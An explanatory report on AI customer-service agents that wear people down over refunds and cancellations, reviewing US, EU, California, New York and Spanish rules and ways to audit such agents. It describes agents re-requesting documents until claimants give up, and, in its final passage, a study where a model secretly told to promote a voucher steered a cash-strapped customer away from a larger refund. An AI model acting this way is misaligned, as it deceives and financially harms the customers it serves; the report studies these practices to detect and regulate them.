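A company generally needs consent to make AI calls to a mobile phone, but once it has consent, the law sets no weekly maximum. People often consent without thinking about it. The FCC has long treated giving a lender your mobile number as consent to calls about the debt. Someone who gave a lender their number on a loan application years ago may therefore have consented to calls from an AI agent that didn't exist at the time.

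The restrictions are looser for non-advertising calls to landlines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). Sales calls face further limits, whoever makes them. Telemarketers can typically call only between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. If a number is on the National Do Not Call Registry, they also need written consent or an existing business relationship. The limit on hours protects people's sleep, but an AI agent can work all 13 permitted hours each day without a second shift.

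Withdrawing consent can take more than one request. The FCC adopted a rule that would let a single request end all automated calls and texts from a company, but it has delayed that requirement until 31 January 2027. Until then, someone who replies "stop" to a company's text may still get its automated calls if they had also agreed to those.

The Act's penalties are better suited to deterring cheap calls than the $1,000 maximum for debt collectors. People can sue for $500 per unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. If one unlawful call in 10,000 led to a $500 payment, the average cost of each call would rise by 5 cents, more than the 3 cents it costs to make the call.

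Financial penalties deter only companies that people can find and that have the money to pay. The Congressional Research Service reports that the government collected none of the penalties it imposed for illegal robocalls in 2023. Between January 2018 and November 2023, the FCC referred nine cases to the Justice Department, which actively tried to collect in two. Many illegal callers are overseas.

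### Courts no longer have to follow the FCC

In June 2025 the Supreme Court weakened FCC rulings like the one on AI voices. Its decision in McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson requires federal district courts to interpret the Act for themselves in civil enforcement cases, as Cooley's *McLaughlin Chiropractic* (2025) explains. During the lawsuit, which was about junk faxes, the FCC decided that online fax services didn't count as fax machines, which undermined the claim, according to NCLC's *Supreme Court TCPA Ruling Restricts FCC's Power*. The Supreme Court held that the district court didn't have to accept the FCC's interpretation.

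A company sued over AI calls can now argue that the FCC was wrong to count AI voices as artificial. That argument would probably fail, because a voice produced by software is artificial in the ordinary meaning of the word. The FCC's ruling also cites a 2023 decision by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that described artificial voices as including those produced by AI.

Companies have more room to argue about what counts as making a call with an artificial voice. Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2026) reports a January 2026 Ninth Circuit decision that the provisions on artificial voices cover only how a caller makes or initiates a call. That case involved a video that people had to choose to play. A company might try to extend the reasoning by having an employee say hello before the AI agent takes over. In 2020 the FCC rejected a similar argument about employees who played recorded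 clips during calls, but courts can now disagree with the FCC. Even if courts accepted the argument, ten seconds of an employee's time would cost about 9 cents, three times the price of an AI call attempt.

Agents that write instead of speaking are harder to restrict. After McLaughlin, two district courts reached opposite conclusions about text messages on the same day (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025). In April 2026 an Arizona court rejected the argument that the Act doesn't apply to texts at all, in a case where the plaintiff said he had received 350 unwanted marketing messages (Orrick, *Court rejects argument that Telephone Consumer Protection Act does not cover text*, 2026). Two months later, a Texas court dismissed a claim against the debt collector Jefferson Capital because the Act's section on artificial voices didn't cover the company's texts (TCPAWorld, *CASE DISMISSED*, 2026). The Arizona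 and Texas decisions can both be right, because the Act has separate rules on artificial voices and on the Do Not Call Registry. A company that texts people on the registry may be breaking the law even if no voice is involved.

The advocacy group Club for Growth has asked the FCC to waive the consent rule for noncommercial political calls to mobile phones, including calls with AI voices. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) invited comments on the request on 4 September 2026. The deadline for replies was 19 October.

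Under the proposal, each caller could make up to three calls in 30 days and would have 10 days to act on a request to stop. Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, objects that the cap is meaningless because so many campaigns and committees could call. If 20 callers each made all three calls, a voter would get 60 calls in 30 days. Regulation F has the same weakness when several collectors hold a person's debts.

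### Undoing a sale

A cooling-off period lets buyers cancel a purchase they were pressured into, but it doesn't limit how long a seller can press them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Cooling-Off Rule lets people cancel some purchases until midnight on the third business day after the sale. It covers sales of $25 or more at the buyer's home and $130 or more at temporary locations, such as hotel meeting rooms. It does not cover sales made entirely by phone, by post or online.

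Suppose a salesman spends two hours in a woman's living room and sells her a $400 vacuum cleaner. She can cancel the next day. If an AI agent sells her the same vacuum cleaner after two hours on the phone, that right doesn't apply, and she has to rely on state law or the seller's returns policy. The difference is partly reasonable, since it is easier to hang up than to get a salesman out of the house. But people who find it hard to hang up are also the most likely to buy something they don't want after two hours.

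For phone sales, the FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule limits calling hours, requires sellers to respect requests not to call again, and bans calling or talking to someone repeatedly or continuously with intent to annoy, abuse or harass them. It doesn't give buyers a general right to cancel a purchase because they changed their minds.

Neither rule would help the woman who accepted a $40 voucher instead of her $120 refund. She settled a claim and didn't buy anything, so there is no purchase to cancel.

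### Persistence and pressure in EU law

Phone sales are easier to undo in the EU. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, people generally have 14 days to withdraw from a contract made by phone or online, without giving a reason. If the seller doesn't tell them about this right, they get up to 12 months more. The right has exceptions, such as hotel bookings for particular dates. Customers still have to remember to withdraw, but they can do it with one message, without arguing with an agent. Countries may also require sellers to confirm phone offers in writing, and the customer then isn't bound until they accept in writing.

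The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also bans persistent and unwanted solicitations by phone, email or other remote media. It doesn't define how many calls count as persistent, but a regulator doesn't need to prove that the calls changed anyone's decision. The ban has an exception for enforcing a contract where national law justifies it, which gives debt collectors more freedom than sellers. EU privacy law also requires consent for marketing through automated calling systems that work without human intervention. An AI agent that dials and talks by itself seems to be such a system.

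The directive's broader ban on aggressive practices could apply to refunds. A practice is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs an average consumer's freedom of choice and is likely to lead to a decision the consumer wouldn't otherwise make. Deciding not to use a contractual right counts as such a decision. Courts consider the practice's timing and persistence, and whether the company imposed burdensome or disproportionate barriers on people trying to use their rights.

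This is close to a legal description of sludge. If an AI agent kept asking the woman for a receipt she had already sent until she gave up, a regulator could argue that the requests were a disproportionate barrier. That would be hard to prove from one call, since an agent might have a good reason to ask again. The company's records of thousands of calls would be much better evidence, especially if the agent asked most people who had sent a receipt twice to send it a third time.

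A more specific rule bars insurers from demanding documents that couldn't reasonably be relevant to a claim, or systematically ignoring letters about it, in order to discourage people from using their rights. An AI agent that replies to every letter within seconds could still break this rule by demanding irrelevant documents.

The EU's AI Act, whose first bans took effect in February 2025, covers more extreme cases. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the distortion significantly weakens their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also covers systems that have this effect even if the company didn't intend the harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide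 annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Losing $80 by accepting a voucher is unlikely to count as significant harm to one person, though losing one's savings probably would. The wording also covers harm to groups, so a regulator might add up small losses across many customers, but that argument is less certain. The ban is also difficult to apply to attrition, because politely repeating a request isn't obviously a manipulative technique. It would be easier to apply to an agent designed to detect tiredness in someone's voice and then press harder.

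Another part of the Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again if significant harm is likely. This might cover someone in severe financial difficulty, but the list doesn't include ordinary tiredness after work.

### Limits on calls and limits on conversations

These rules limit four different things, and cheap AI time affects each of them differently:

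| What the law limits | Main examples | What an AI agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Number of calls | Seven per debt in seven days under Regulation F | Prolong each conversation |
| Hour of the call | 8 a.m. to 9 p.m. for US telemarketers | Call throughout the day |
| Consent | US rules on artificial voices, EU rules on automated marketing | Keep calling people who once agreed |
| Outcome | Withdrawal periods, EU bans on aggressive practices and manipulation | Press for settlements that people can't cancel, or cause losses too small or hard to prove |

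None of these rules limits how long a conversation can last or how many times an agent can repeat an offer. The closest US limit is the ban, in both the debt collection law and the Telemarketing Sales Rule, on engaging someone in conversation "repeatedly or continuously" to harass them. A three-hour call could violate that ban, but someone would have to show that the company meant to annoy, abuse or harass, and the company would reply that the person could have hung up.

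Regulation F makes this slightly harder to prove. A collector that stays within the call limits is presumed to have complied with the whole ban on repeated or continuous calls and conversations. One very long call is well within those limits. The CFPB's list of reasons to overturn the presumption includes the pattern of calls and voicemails and what the two sides said earlier, but not the length of a conversation. The list isn't exhaustive, so a court could still consider length.

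This gap probably matters little for debt calls, since people can hang up and most conversations are short. It matters more when someone calls a company to get a refund or cancel a subscription, because hanging up means giving up for now. The limits on the number of calls, calling hours and artificial voices don't help the caller, because they apply to calls that companies make.

In the EU, a customer trying to get a refund can cite the ban on disproportionate barriers. In the US, apart from any specific right to cancel or reach a person, she depends mostly on general consumer law, such as the FTC's ban on unfair practices. The FTC can treat small losses to many people as a substantial injury, so $120 refunds aren't too small for it to pursue. But it would need to find out that people were giving up, and a company's call records may show only that they hung up.

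## Legal rights to reach a person and to cancel

Some newer laws try to help customers who contact a company, either by promising them a way to get past the software to an employee or by letting them cancel a contract without talking to anyone. California's Right to Human Customer Service Act (AB 1609) is one of the most specific. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2026, as *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

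### What California requires

Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces, the Act covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue. It protects people whose account address is in California, and it leaves out free versions of a service. A customer of one of these companies can expect the following:

1. If she is likely to mistake a chatbot for a person, the company must tell her that it isn't one.
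2. During business hours she can ask for a person on any channel the company uses for customer service, with an ordinary command such as a menu choice or a spoken request.
3. The company must then try either to connect her within 15 minutes or to give her an appointment, within one business day, at which an employee will contact her.
4. Once she has reached someone, the company must try to keep each further wait to 15 minutes and all the waiting, including queues for a supervisor, to an hour.

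The Act defines a customer service chatbot as an AI system that converses in natural language, gives adaptive, human-like answers and handles sales, delivery or support. A touch-tone menu doesn't meet this definition, so the company doesn't have to announce it, but callers can still ask for a person.

The company must disclose the chatbot and offer a way to ask for a person, but it only has to make a "good faith effort" to meet the time limits. It meets that standard if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed and intended to achieve compliance. If it staffs its lines sensibly and a caller still waits 40 minutes on a busy day, it probably hasn't broken the law. Doctorow (2026), in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots*, writes that a human must pick up within 15 minutes, which is a stronger requirement than the one in the law's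 text.

The company can also choose the appointment over the 15-minute connection every time. The Act doesn't require the appointment to suit the customer, and someone who can't take calls at work may miss it. A company can meet the Act's definition of regular business hours by being open ten hours a day on weekdays, so a customer who is free only at 9 p.m. may have no right to reach anyone.

The Act excuses companies during outages, emergencies and other events beyond their control, and the 15-minute limit doesn't apply to emails, web forms or voicemails. It exempts hospitals, including their billing departments, and credit reporting agencies, which are the subject of most complaints to the CFPB. It exempts phone and water services only if they are subject to the state utility commission's own service rules and comply with them, and it doesn't mention electricity or gas. Doctorow describes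 the exemptions more broadly, as also covering phone companies, internet providers and utilities.

Only public prosecutors, not customers, can sue under the Act. They can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. If each violation saved a company a $120 refund, prosecutors would have to win a $10,000 penalty for more than about one violation in 83 to make delay unprofitable. This assumes each mishandled call counts as a separate violation, which the Act doesn't specify. Prosecutors also need evidence, and Doctorow points out that Californians can't legally record a call without the other side's consent. A phone's call log would show how long the call lasted, but not what the customer asked for.

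### How five minutes became fifteen

The bill began much stricter. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), testimony from a libertarian think tank, describes a five-minute deadline. A coalition led by the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2026), opposed that version in April, and lawmakers later changed most of what it disliked:

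| | March 2026 version | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a person | 5 minutes | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Total time on hold | 10 minutes | One hour |
| Phone line | Apparently compulsory, even for online companies | Not compulsory for companies without one |
| Penalty | $10,000 per violation, for a pattern or practice | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 |

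Supporters of the bill argued that chatbots misunderstand complicated problems and trap people in loops, and that customers miss hours of work over simple matters. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), an analysis for lawmakers, said of chatbots that "everybody hates them". A regional branch of the Communications Workers of America sponsored the bill, and most of the other listed supporters were also unions. The unions had an interest in protecting jobs as well as customers, but that doesn't make the complaints about loops less accurate.

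CalChamber's best argument concerned fraud. If a caller says he is the executor of a dead customer's estate and wants to move her pension, the employee has to verify the death, his identity and his legal authority. A ten-minute limit on hold time would pressure the employee to skip one of these checks. The final version allows an hour and requires only an effort to meet that limit, so this objection is now much weaker. Companies also warned that they would have to staff their lines for the busiest hour of the year. The appointment option mostly solves that problem, and CalChamber did not estimate the remaining costs.

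Internet Works, a trade group, argued that the bill would discourage useful AI, because offering a chatbot to even a few users could trigger costly duties towards all of them. But under the final text, a large company must provide a way to reach a person whether or not it uses a chatbot, so dropping the chatbot would free it only from the disclosure rules.

In June, CalChamber (2026) asked lawmakers to clarify whether connecting a customer to "any live representative" would be enough, or whether the representative had to be able to resolve the issue. This distinction matters to someone owed a refund. Under the bill's final text, anyone who provides customer service for the company qualifies, regardless of their skill or authority.

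According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), the software suppliers Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are already adapting by building the transfer to a person into their AI products, and Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. That pricing makes transfers cheaper for companies that use Zendesk, but it also gives Zendesk a reason to avoid them.

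### New York's proposal and rights to a review

In October 2026, New York City proposed a rule that would make it a deceptive and unconscionable trade practice to promise customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably send people to menus that don't address their problem, or give them irrelevant or wrong answers. The rule would cover old phone menus as well as AI agents. Samuel Levine, the commissioner responsible, said companies had used technology to "ignore customer complaints, stymie refunds" (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*).

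Under the rule described in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026), the city would presume that a business is breaking the rule if it offers no route to a person, and the business would have to show otherwise. An acceptable route would be a single step, such as pressing 0, that puts the customer in a queue and gives an estimated wait. If nobody is free or the queue is too long, the business could offer an alternative such as an email address or a voicemail with a stated time for the reply. One anonymous commenter, who only wanted to leave a message for the pharmacy, had to yell at an AI phone system for more than four minutes to do so.

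Other laws give people a right to human review of certain automated decisions. From January 2027, Colorado will let people ask for a review after an algorithm makes a "consequential" decision against them. The reviewer must be a trained person with the authority to overturn the decision, an authority missing from California's Act. But Elliott (2026), in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, objects that such laws cover matters like credit, housing and health care but not ordinary disputes over money. He describes a PayPal customer, Amy Pollick, who lost $125 to hackers. The company's chatbot offered her a human four times, and she typed "Yes" each time, but it never connected her.

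In August 2024, the White House promised that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would start work on a rule letting customers reach a person by pressing one button. Elliott reports that the bureau never proposed such a rule.

### The EU and Spain

EU Directive 2023/2673 gives consumers a new right to human intervention when they buy financial services at a distance, such as a loan or an insurance policy bought online. If the seller uses online tools such as chatbots, the customer can ask for a person before signing the contract and, "in justified cases", afterwards. Wilson (2026), in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, describes this as a right for shoppers in general, but it doesn't cover complaints about a parcel or a hotel.

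The directive was due to apply from 19 June 2026, but Wilson reported on 3 July that Ireland's finance department was still implementing it. Its main purpose is to help people understand what they are about to buy. An insurance customer whose claim has stalled would have to argue that hers is a justified case.

Spain went further at the end of 2025 with a general law on customer service. It covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy, transport and telecoms. They have to answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average, put callers through to a person on request, and reply to complaints within 15 working days. The reply deadline matters most for refunds, because a company can't meet it by answering the phone quickly and then passing the customer around. The company can still refuse, and the customer then has to go to a regulator, an arbitrator or a court.

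### One refund under these rules

Suppose the woman with the $120 claim lives in California, and the company is large enough for the Act to cover it. She can ask for a person in her first sentence, without giving the AI agent her booking number or sending the receipt again, because lawmakers did not adopt CalChamber's request that the right apply only after the chatbot has failed. But the 15 minutes start only when she asks, and if the agent keeps telling her that it is looking into the refund, she might wait an hour before asking.

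Reaching an employee helps her a little even if he can't issue the refund, because wearing her down costs the company far more with his time than with software. But keeping her on hold is still cheap for the company. The hour of waiting that the Act allows takes up $30 worth of her time, so the call is worth making only if her chance of getting the refund is better than 25%, before counting any time spent talking.

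If the employee can approve no more than $40, the customer is back in the two-level system that Dukes and Zhu modelled and has to queue again for a manager. The Act counts that queue towards the one-hour total, so a company can't avoid the limit by passing her from one department to the next. The Act doesn't specify whether the hour restarts if she gives up and calls again the next day.

New York's proposed rule fits her problem better in one respect, because the city could penalise repeated irrelevant answers without showing how long she waited. An agent that keeps asking her for a receipt it already has is giving such answers.

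Another California law, AB 578 on food delivery, is a stronger model. According to the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline, its principle is that automation can't be the only option when there is a live dispute about money. The law also requires a full refund when the food never arrives. The customer can therefore reach a person and knows what the company owes her, and the company gains less by delaying because it has no discretion over the refund.

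It will take a while to find out whether these rights get people paid, because California's Act has not taken effect, Spanish companies have until late December 2026 to adapt, and New York's rule is only a proposal. In the Taobao experiment, the customers who reached a person only after getting upset did worst. A right to ask for a person at the beginning could help by preventing some of these late transfers.

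Answering calls quickly hasn't been enough to make most people challenge refusals by private Medicare plans, which insure older Americans. Federal rules already require these plans to answer 80% of calls within 30 seconds and to keep the average hold under two minutes. Yet KFF found that in 2023 patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of the plans' refusals to approve treatment in advance, even though 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. Nobody knows how many would have appealed if the phones had been slower.

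### Leaving a subscription

The right to cancel should be easier to protect than the right to a refund. The company doesn't have to agree to anything or check a receipt, so the law can let customers cancel without a conversation.

The US Federal Trade Commission's click-to-cancel rule of October 2024 would have required companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up, and to let people who joined online leave online. In July 2025, days before the main provisions were due to take effect, the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down on procedural grounds. The court said the commission had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits that it must publish for any rule with an annual economic effect above $100 million. Bode (2026), in *NYC Passes Click To Cancel Rules As Lina Khan Lives On*, blames judges hostile to regulation.

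Even that rule would have let an AI agent keep making offers to a customer who was trying to cancel. An earlier draft barred companies from doing this unless the customer first agreed to hear the offers, but the commission dropped that requirement from the final version. A California law in force since July 2025 is stricter about phone calls. A company may make an offer to someone who calls to cancel, but it must first tell her that she can complete the cancellation at any time by saying she wants to cancel. Once she says so, the company must stop making offers and promptly process the cancellation, even if an AI agent is handling the call.

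The commission started again in early 2026 with a general request for comments, the first stage of making a new rule. In the meantime it has sued companies one at a time under a 2010 law that requires "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring online charges. Its largest case was against Amazon, over people who had subscribed to Prime without meaning to or had struggled to cancel. According to the complaint, cancelling involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, and Amazon staff called the process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War.

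Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion: a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million people. It also agreed to let customers cancel by the same method they used to join, through a process that isn't difficult, costly or time-consuming. The settlement is evidence that hard-to-cancel subscriptions can become very expensive for a company. But it came more than two years after the commission sued, and few companies are large enough to attract a similar case.

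New York City has passed its own click-to-cancel rule, as Bode reported in July 2026. The city's original proposal covered any business with a customer in the city, wherever the business is based, according to Newsday. The same month, the NYC Mayor's Office (2026) announced plans for an online portal for complaints about subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The portal could give the city the kind of evidence that prosecutors will find hard to collect under California's Act, because a thousand similar complaints against one company are much stronger evidence than one person's failed cancellation.

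Since 19 June 2026, EU law has required companies that sell through a website or app to provide a withdrawal button for contracts that carry a right of withdrawal. Unlike the right to human intervention in the same directive, this requirement covers ordinary goods and services as well as financial ones. The customer presses the button, confirms, and receives an acknowledgement with the date and time. The button works only during the withdrawal period, usually 14 days, so a customer can't use it to end a gym contract in its eighth month. Germany has required a separate button for ending continuing contracts made online since 2022, and France has had a similar rule since 2023.

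The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 takes a broader approach to subscriptions. It will require companies to send reminders before renewals, give customers a second cooling-off period after a free trial, and let them leave without any steps that aren't "reasonably necessary". That wording should rule out AI agents that require a conversation before cancelling. The government had planned to bring these rules into force in spring 2026 but has postponed them.

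Easy cancellation stops future charges but doesn't refund past ones. In the Amazon settlement, people who had joined through certain sign-up pages and hardly used Prime received up to $51 automatically. People who qualified because they had tried and failed to cancel online had to file a claim.

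## How to test whether an agent wins by wearing people down

To detect attrition, an investigator has to start with everyone who has a valid claim and follow each of them until the company pays or the person stops trying. The company's refund and call records are not enough, because they show who was paid and who hung up but not how many people gave up on money the company owed them.

### Sludge audits

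A sludge audit measures the friction in a process. The auditor lists the steps a person has to take, times each one, and counts how many people drop out at each step. The New South Wales Behavioural Insights Unit's *Making government easier by eliminating ‘sludge’* sets out a version for the Australian state's public services. This version estimates how long a process takes and what that time costs the customer and the government, and rates the customer's experience of each step on a set of scales.

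In 2021, 11 teams from the state's Department of Customer Service each audited one process this way, according to the NSW Government's *The world's first sludge-a-thon to eliminate sludge and improve customer experience*. They learned the method in workshops, looked for sludge in their chosen process, and then worked on removing it. The unit has also worked on sludge in booking and attending child health checks, and its staff presented that project at a session recorded in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *BI topics*.

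These agencies wanted more people to finish the process, but a company that profits when people give up could time every step accurately and change nothing. An outside auditor therefore needs the drop-out counts as well as the times. The OECD's *Fixing frictions: sludge audits around the world* recommends a fixed step-by-step method, partly because it makes results comparable. A regulator could then compare one airline's refund process with another's.

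The invented numbers below show what an audit of an AI agent on a refund line might find. All 1,000 people have a valid $120 claim.

| Step | Customer's time | People who reach it | People who give up there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the booking | 6 minutes | 1,000 | 40 |
| Send the receipt | 10 minutes | 960 | 90 |
| Send the receipt again | 12 minutes | 870 | 130 |
| Wait for someone who can pay | 8 minutes | 740 | 50 |

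In total, 310 people give up and 690 get their money after 36 minutes. More people quit at the repeated request for a receipt than at any other step. If the company dropped that request, and the same share of people still left during the final wait, about 189 would give up instead of 310. The number would probably be higher, because people who would quit over a second receipt are more likely to quit during an eight-minute wait.

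AI can also do the auditing, and it can go through a process hundreds of times. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) tested AI auditors on dark patterns, which are designs that steer people against their own interests. The auditors were reliable when the evidence was visible on one screen and worst when it was spread over several steps. They scored 54.8% at finding hidden information, on a measure where 100% means no misses and no false alarms. Attrition is nearly always spread over several steps, so a person should still go through the process.

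### Five measures

Call centres use "abandonment" for callers who hang up before anyone answers. The abandonment rate that matters here is the share of people with a valid claim who stop pursuing it before it is settled. Four other measures help to show how they were worn down:

| Measure | What to count | Easy mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Abandonment rate among valid claims | Everyone with a valid claim who stops before it is settled | Leaving out people who quit before giving a booking number |
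| Time to a correct outcome | All the customer's time, including holds and repeat calls, until the right amount arrives | Averaging only over people who finished |
| Contacts after a refusal | Calls, texts and emails after someone says no | Counting each phone number separately |
| Requests for a human | How often someone asks before reaching a person | Leaving out people who asked and never reached one |
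| Concessions by turn or minute | How much of the claim the customer has given up at each point | Looking only at the final settlement |

The average time to resolve a claim can be misleading because it leaves out people who quit. If people abandon the slowest cases, the average falls. It is safer to report the share of all people with valid claims who had received the full amount after 7, 30 and 90 days.

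A test should count all the contacts each person receives from the agent after refusing, even if they come from different numbers. *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem* (2026) found 783 consumer complaints that phone opt-outs hadn't worked. Some people had sent "STOP" repeatedly but kept getting messages from new numbers, which a separate count for each number would miss. The complaints can't show how often opt-outs fail, because people whose opt-outs worked don't complain.

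*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) tracks how many dollars AI negotiators have conceded by each turn. By its second turn, one small model had conceded an average of $3.50 before training on persuasive conversations and $49.71 after. Both sides were AI, so the figures don't measure how people behave, but tracking customers' concessions the same way during refund calls would show whether they accept less at the start or only after half an hour.

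### Why the usual scores miss people who leave

Satisfaction surveys mostly reach people who finished the process, and scoring the calls themselves doesn't necessarily fix this. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) reproduces instructions under which an AI grader of call centre staff must record a good experience if the customer was positive or neutral and showed no dissatisfaction at the end. A call in which a woman calmly says "never mind, then" and gives up $120 could easily be recorded as a good experience.

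Counts of "resolved" cases, like deflection rates, include customers who give up and never call back as successes.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are also invented. An airline has 2,000 customers with valid $120 claims. It randomly sends 1,000 of them to an employee who can pay, and the other 1,000 to the AI agent from the audit above. After 90 days, 12% of the customers sent to the employee have abandoned their claims, compared with 31% of those sent to the agent.

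The difference is 19 percentage points, or 190 people, which at $120 each saves the airline $22,800, or $22.80 for every valid claim. With groups this large, chance could plausibly put the difference between 15.5 and 22.5 points, or $18.60 to $27.00 a claim. If each claim takes one 40-minute call, the agent also saves about $19 a claim in labour costs. So the airline gains more from customers giving up than from cheaper calls, even if it bought the agent only to save on wages.

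The 12% matters as much as the 31% because some people forget a claim or decide it isn't worth any effort. Without a comparison group, we would wrongly attribute those abandoned claims to the agent.

Customers have to be assigned at random to the agent or an employee, because companies otherwise send different kinds of customers to each. An airline might give the agent all the claims with missing receipts, or all the calls that arrive after 9 p.m. Those customers would probably give up more often no matter who answered. Letting customers choose creates a similar problem, since those who insist on an employee may be the ones who would never have given up.

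Someone also has to judge whether each claim is valid before the calls begin, without knowing which group the customer will join. Suppose the airline waits until afterwards and marks 200 of the agent's 310 abandoned claims as "unsubstantiated" because the customers never sent the receipt a second time. Excluding those claims leaves 110 abandoned out of 800, so the rate falls from 31% to 14% and the agent looks almost as good as the direct route. For a cancelled flight, the airline should be able to judge most claims in advance from its own booking and payment records.

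A fair test would also include some invalid claims. If the agent turns away far more of these than employees do, the airline has a defence for some of the agent's questions, though not necessarily for asking them twice.

When researchers cannot assign customers at random, ordinary logs may contain a natural experiment. For example, a chatbot sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) compared the two cases to measure how much a refusal discourages users from returning. For about half of the models with precise estimates, a refusal cut the share of users who came back by 3 to 17 percentage points. For one model, refusals seemed to increase that share, but this turned out to reflect persistent users retrying the request.

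An investigator with a company's logs could compare near-identical claims where the agent happened to ask for another document in some cases and pay in others. The investigator would need to interpret retries carefully, though, because more contact can mean that people are stuck.

### Simulated customers who run out of time

Before releasing an agent, a company can test it on simulated customers, usually played by another AI model. To test whether the agent wears customers down, the tester has to give each customer a valid claim of known value and a time budget. A text simulation has no clock, so the tester also has to convert the word count into speaking time and add any time spent on hold.

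Running the same customers twice, with and without a limit on their patience, makes the result easier to interpret. Suppose the agent pays 95% of valid claims when customers have unlimited patience and 66% when they hang up after 40 minutes (invented figures again). The agent can't settle 5% of the claims however long customers stay, and another 29% go unpaid only because the process takes too long.

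Existing tests include parts of what is needed. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, the simulated caller may hang up after at least five consecutive turns without progress. This is a sensible start, but an agent that keeps asking new questions might appear to be making progress. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) includes simulated customers who repeatedly ask for a human or a manager, so it could be used to count how often an agent ignores such requests.

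Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, recorded how often simulated customers gave up on a conversation. They built 2,500 complaint scenarios from public exchanges between customers and companies on X. In the airline complaints, customers gave up in about 5% of conversations with GPT-5 and 46% of those with the smaller GPT-4o mini. Training a small model on good examples of complaint handling, and then on pairs of better and worse replies, reduced the share of customers who gave up on it from 21% to 4%.

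A low rate doesn't prove that customers got what they were owed. Ng and colleagues found that agents often offered compensation before they understood the complaint. In 92% of the conversations examined, Qwen3-32B offered it in its first reply, when the customer had revealed only about 19% of the relevant information. A quick $40 voucher would keep many people from walking away while leaving them $80 short. The test also had no human agents for comparison.

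The time budgets should come from real people if possible. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which simulates call centres, estimates patience from the call records of two banks. Callers who hang up in the queue show how long they were willing to hold, but if a call is answered after five minutes, we know only that the caller would have waited at least that long. Ignoring answered callers would make people look less patient than they are. One bank's records date from 1999, and people's patience with hold music may differ from their patience with an agent that sounds helpful.

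### How simulated customers differ from real ones

Simulated customers are generally too nice. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 AI simulators play customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, served by the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulators volunteered more information at the start and were less likely to complain when something went wrong. GPT-4o, one of the simulators, was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people.

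When Zhou and colleagues asked a simulator to behave more like a person on 50 tasks, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall match with human behavior got worse.

The gap in patience could be wider outside the study. The participants were paid to play a role, so they had no refund of their own at stake and less reason to hang up than a customer who has to get up early the next day.

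Training simulated users on real conversations helps them match human style. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026), Veyret, Brabant and colleagues trained small models on about 88,000 technical support chats from a telecoms company. Human judges rated the best model almost as realistic as real customers. Yet a program trained to spot fakes classified whole conversations correctly 97.7% of the time, so the fakes differed consistently from real conversations in ways people didn't notice. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks.

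Simulations are still useful for finding faults, such as a loop in which the agent requests the same receipt three times, and for checking whether a new version takes longer than the old one. But they are a poor way to predict what percentage of real customers will give up.

### Benchmarks for manipulation and pressure

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of manipulative chatbot design, gave 14 models 660 prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. Other AI models then checked the replies for six kinds of dark pattern. On average, 48% of replies contained the pattern in question, with rates from 30% to 61% depending on the model.

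DarkBench provides little evidence about attrition. Its "user retention" category, which appeared in 77% of replies, covers replies that encourage a false sense of friendship, not ones that obstruct someone who wants to leave. Each test examines a single reply, and Kran and colleagues note that they didn't cover nagging. The models tested are from 2024 or earlier.

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in a situation closer to a refund dispute. They asked each model which of two options it would recommend to a customer, then secretly instructed it to promote the other one. In one case, a customer short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without the instruction, but when instructed to promote the voucher, it suggested the voucher and gave the customer's money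 troubles as the reason.

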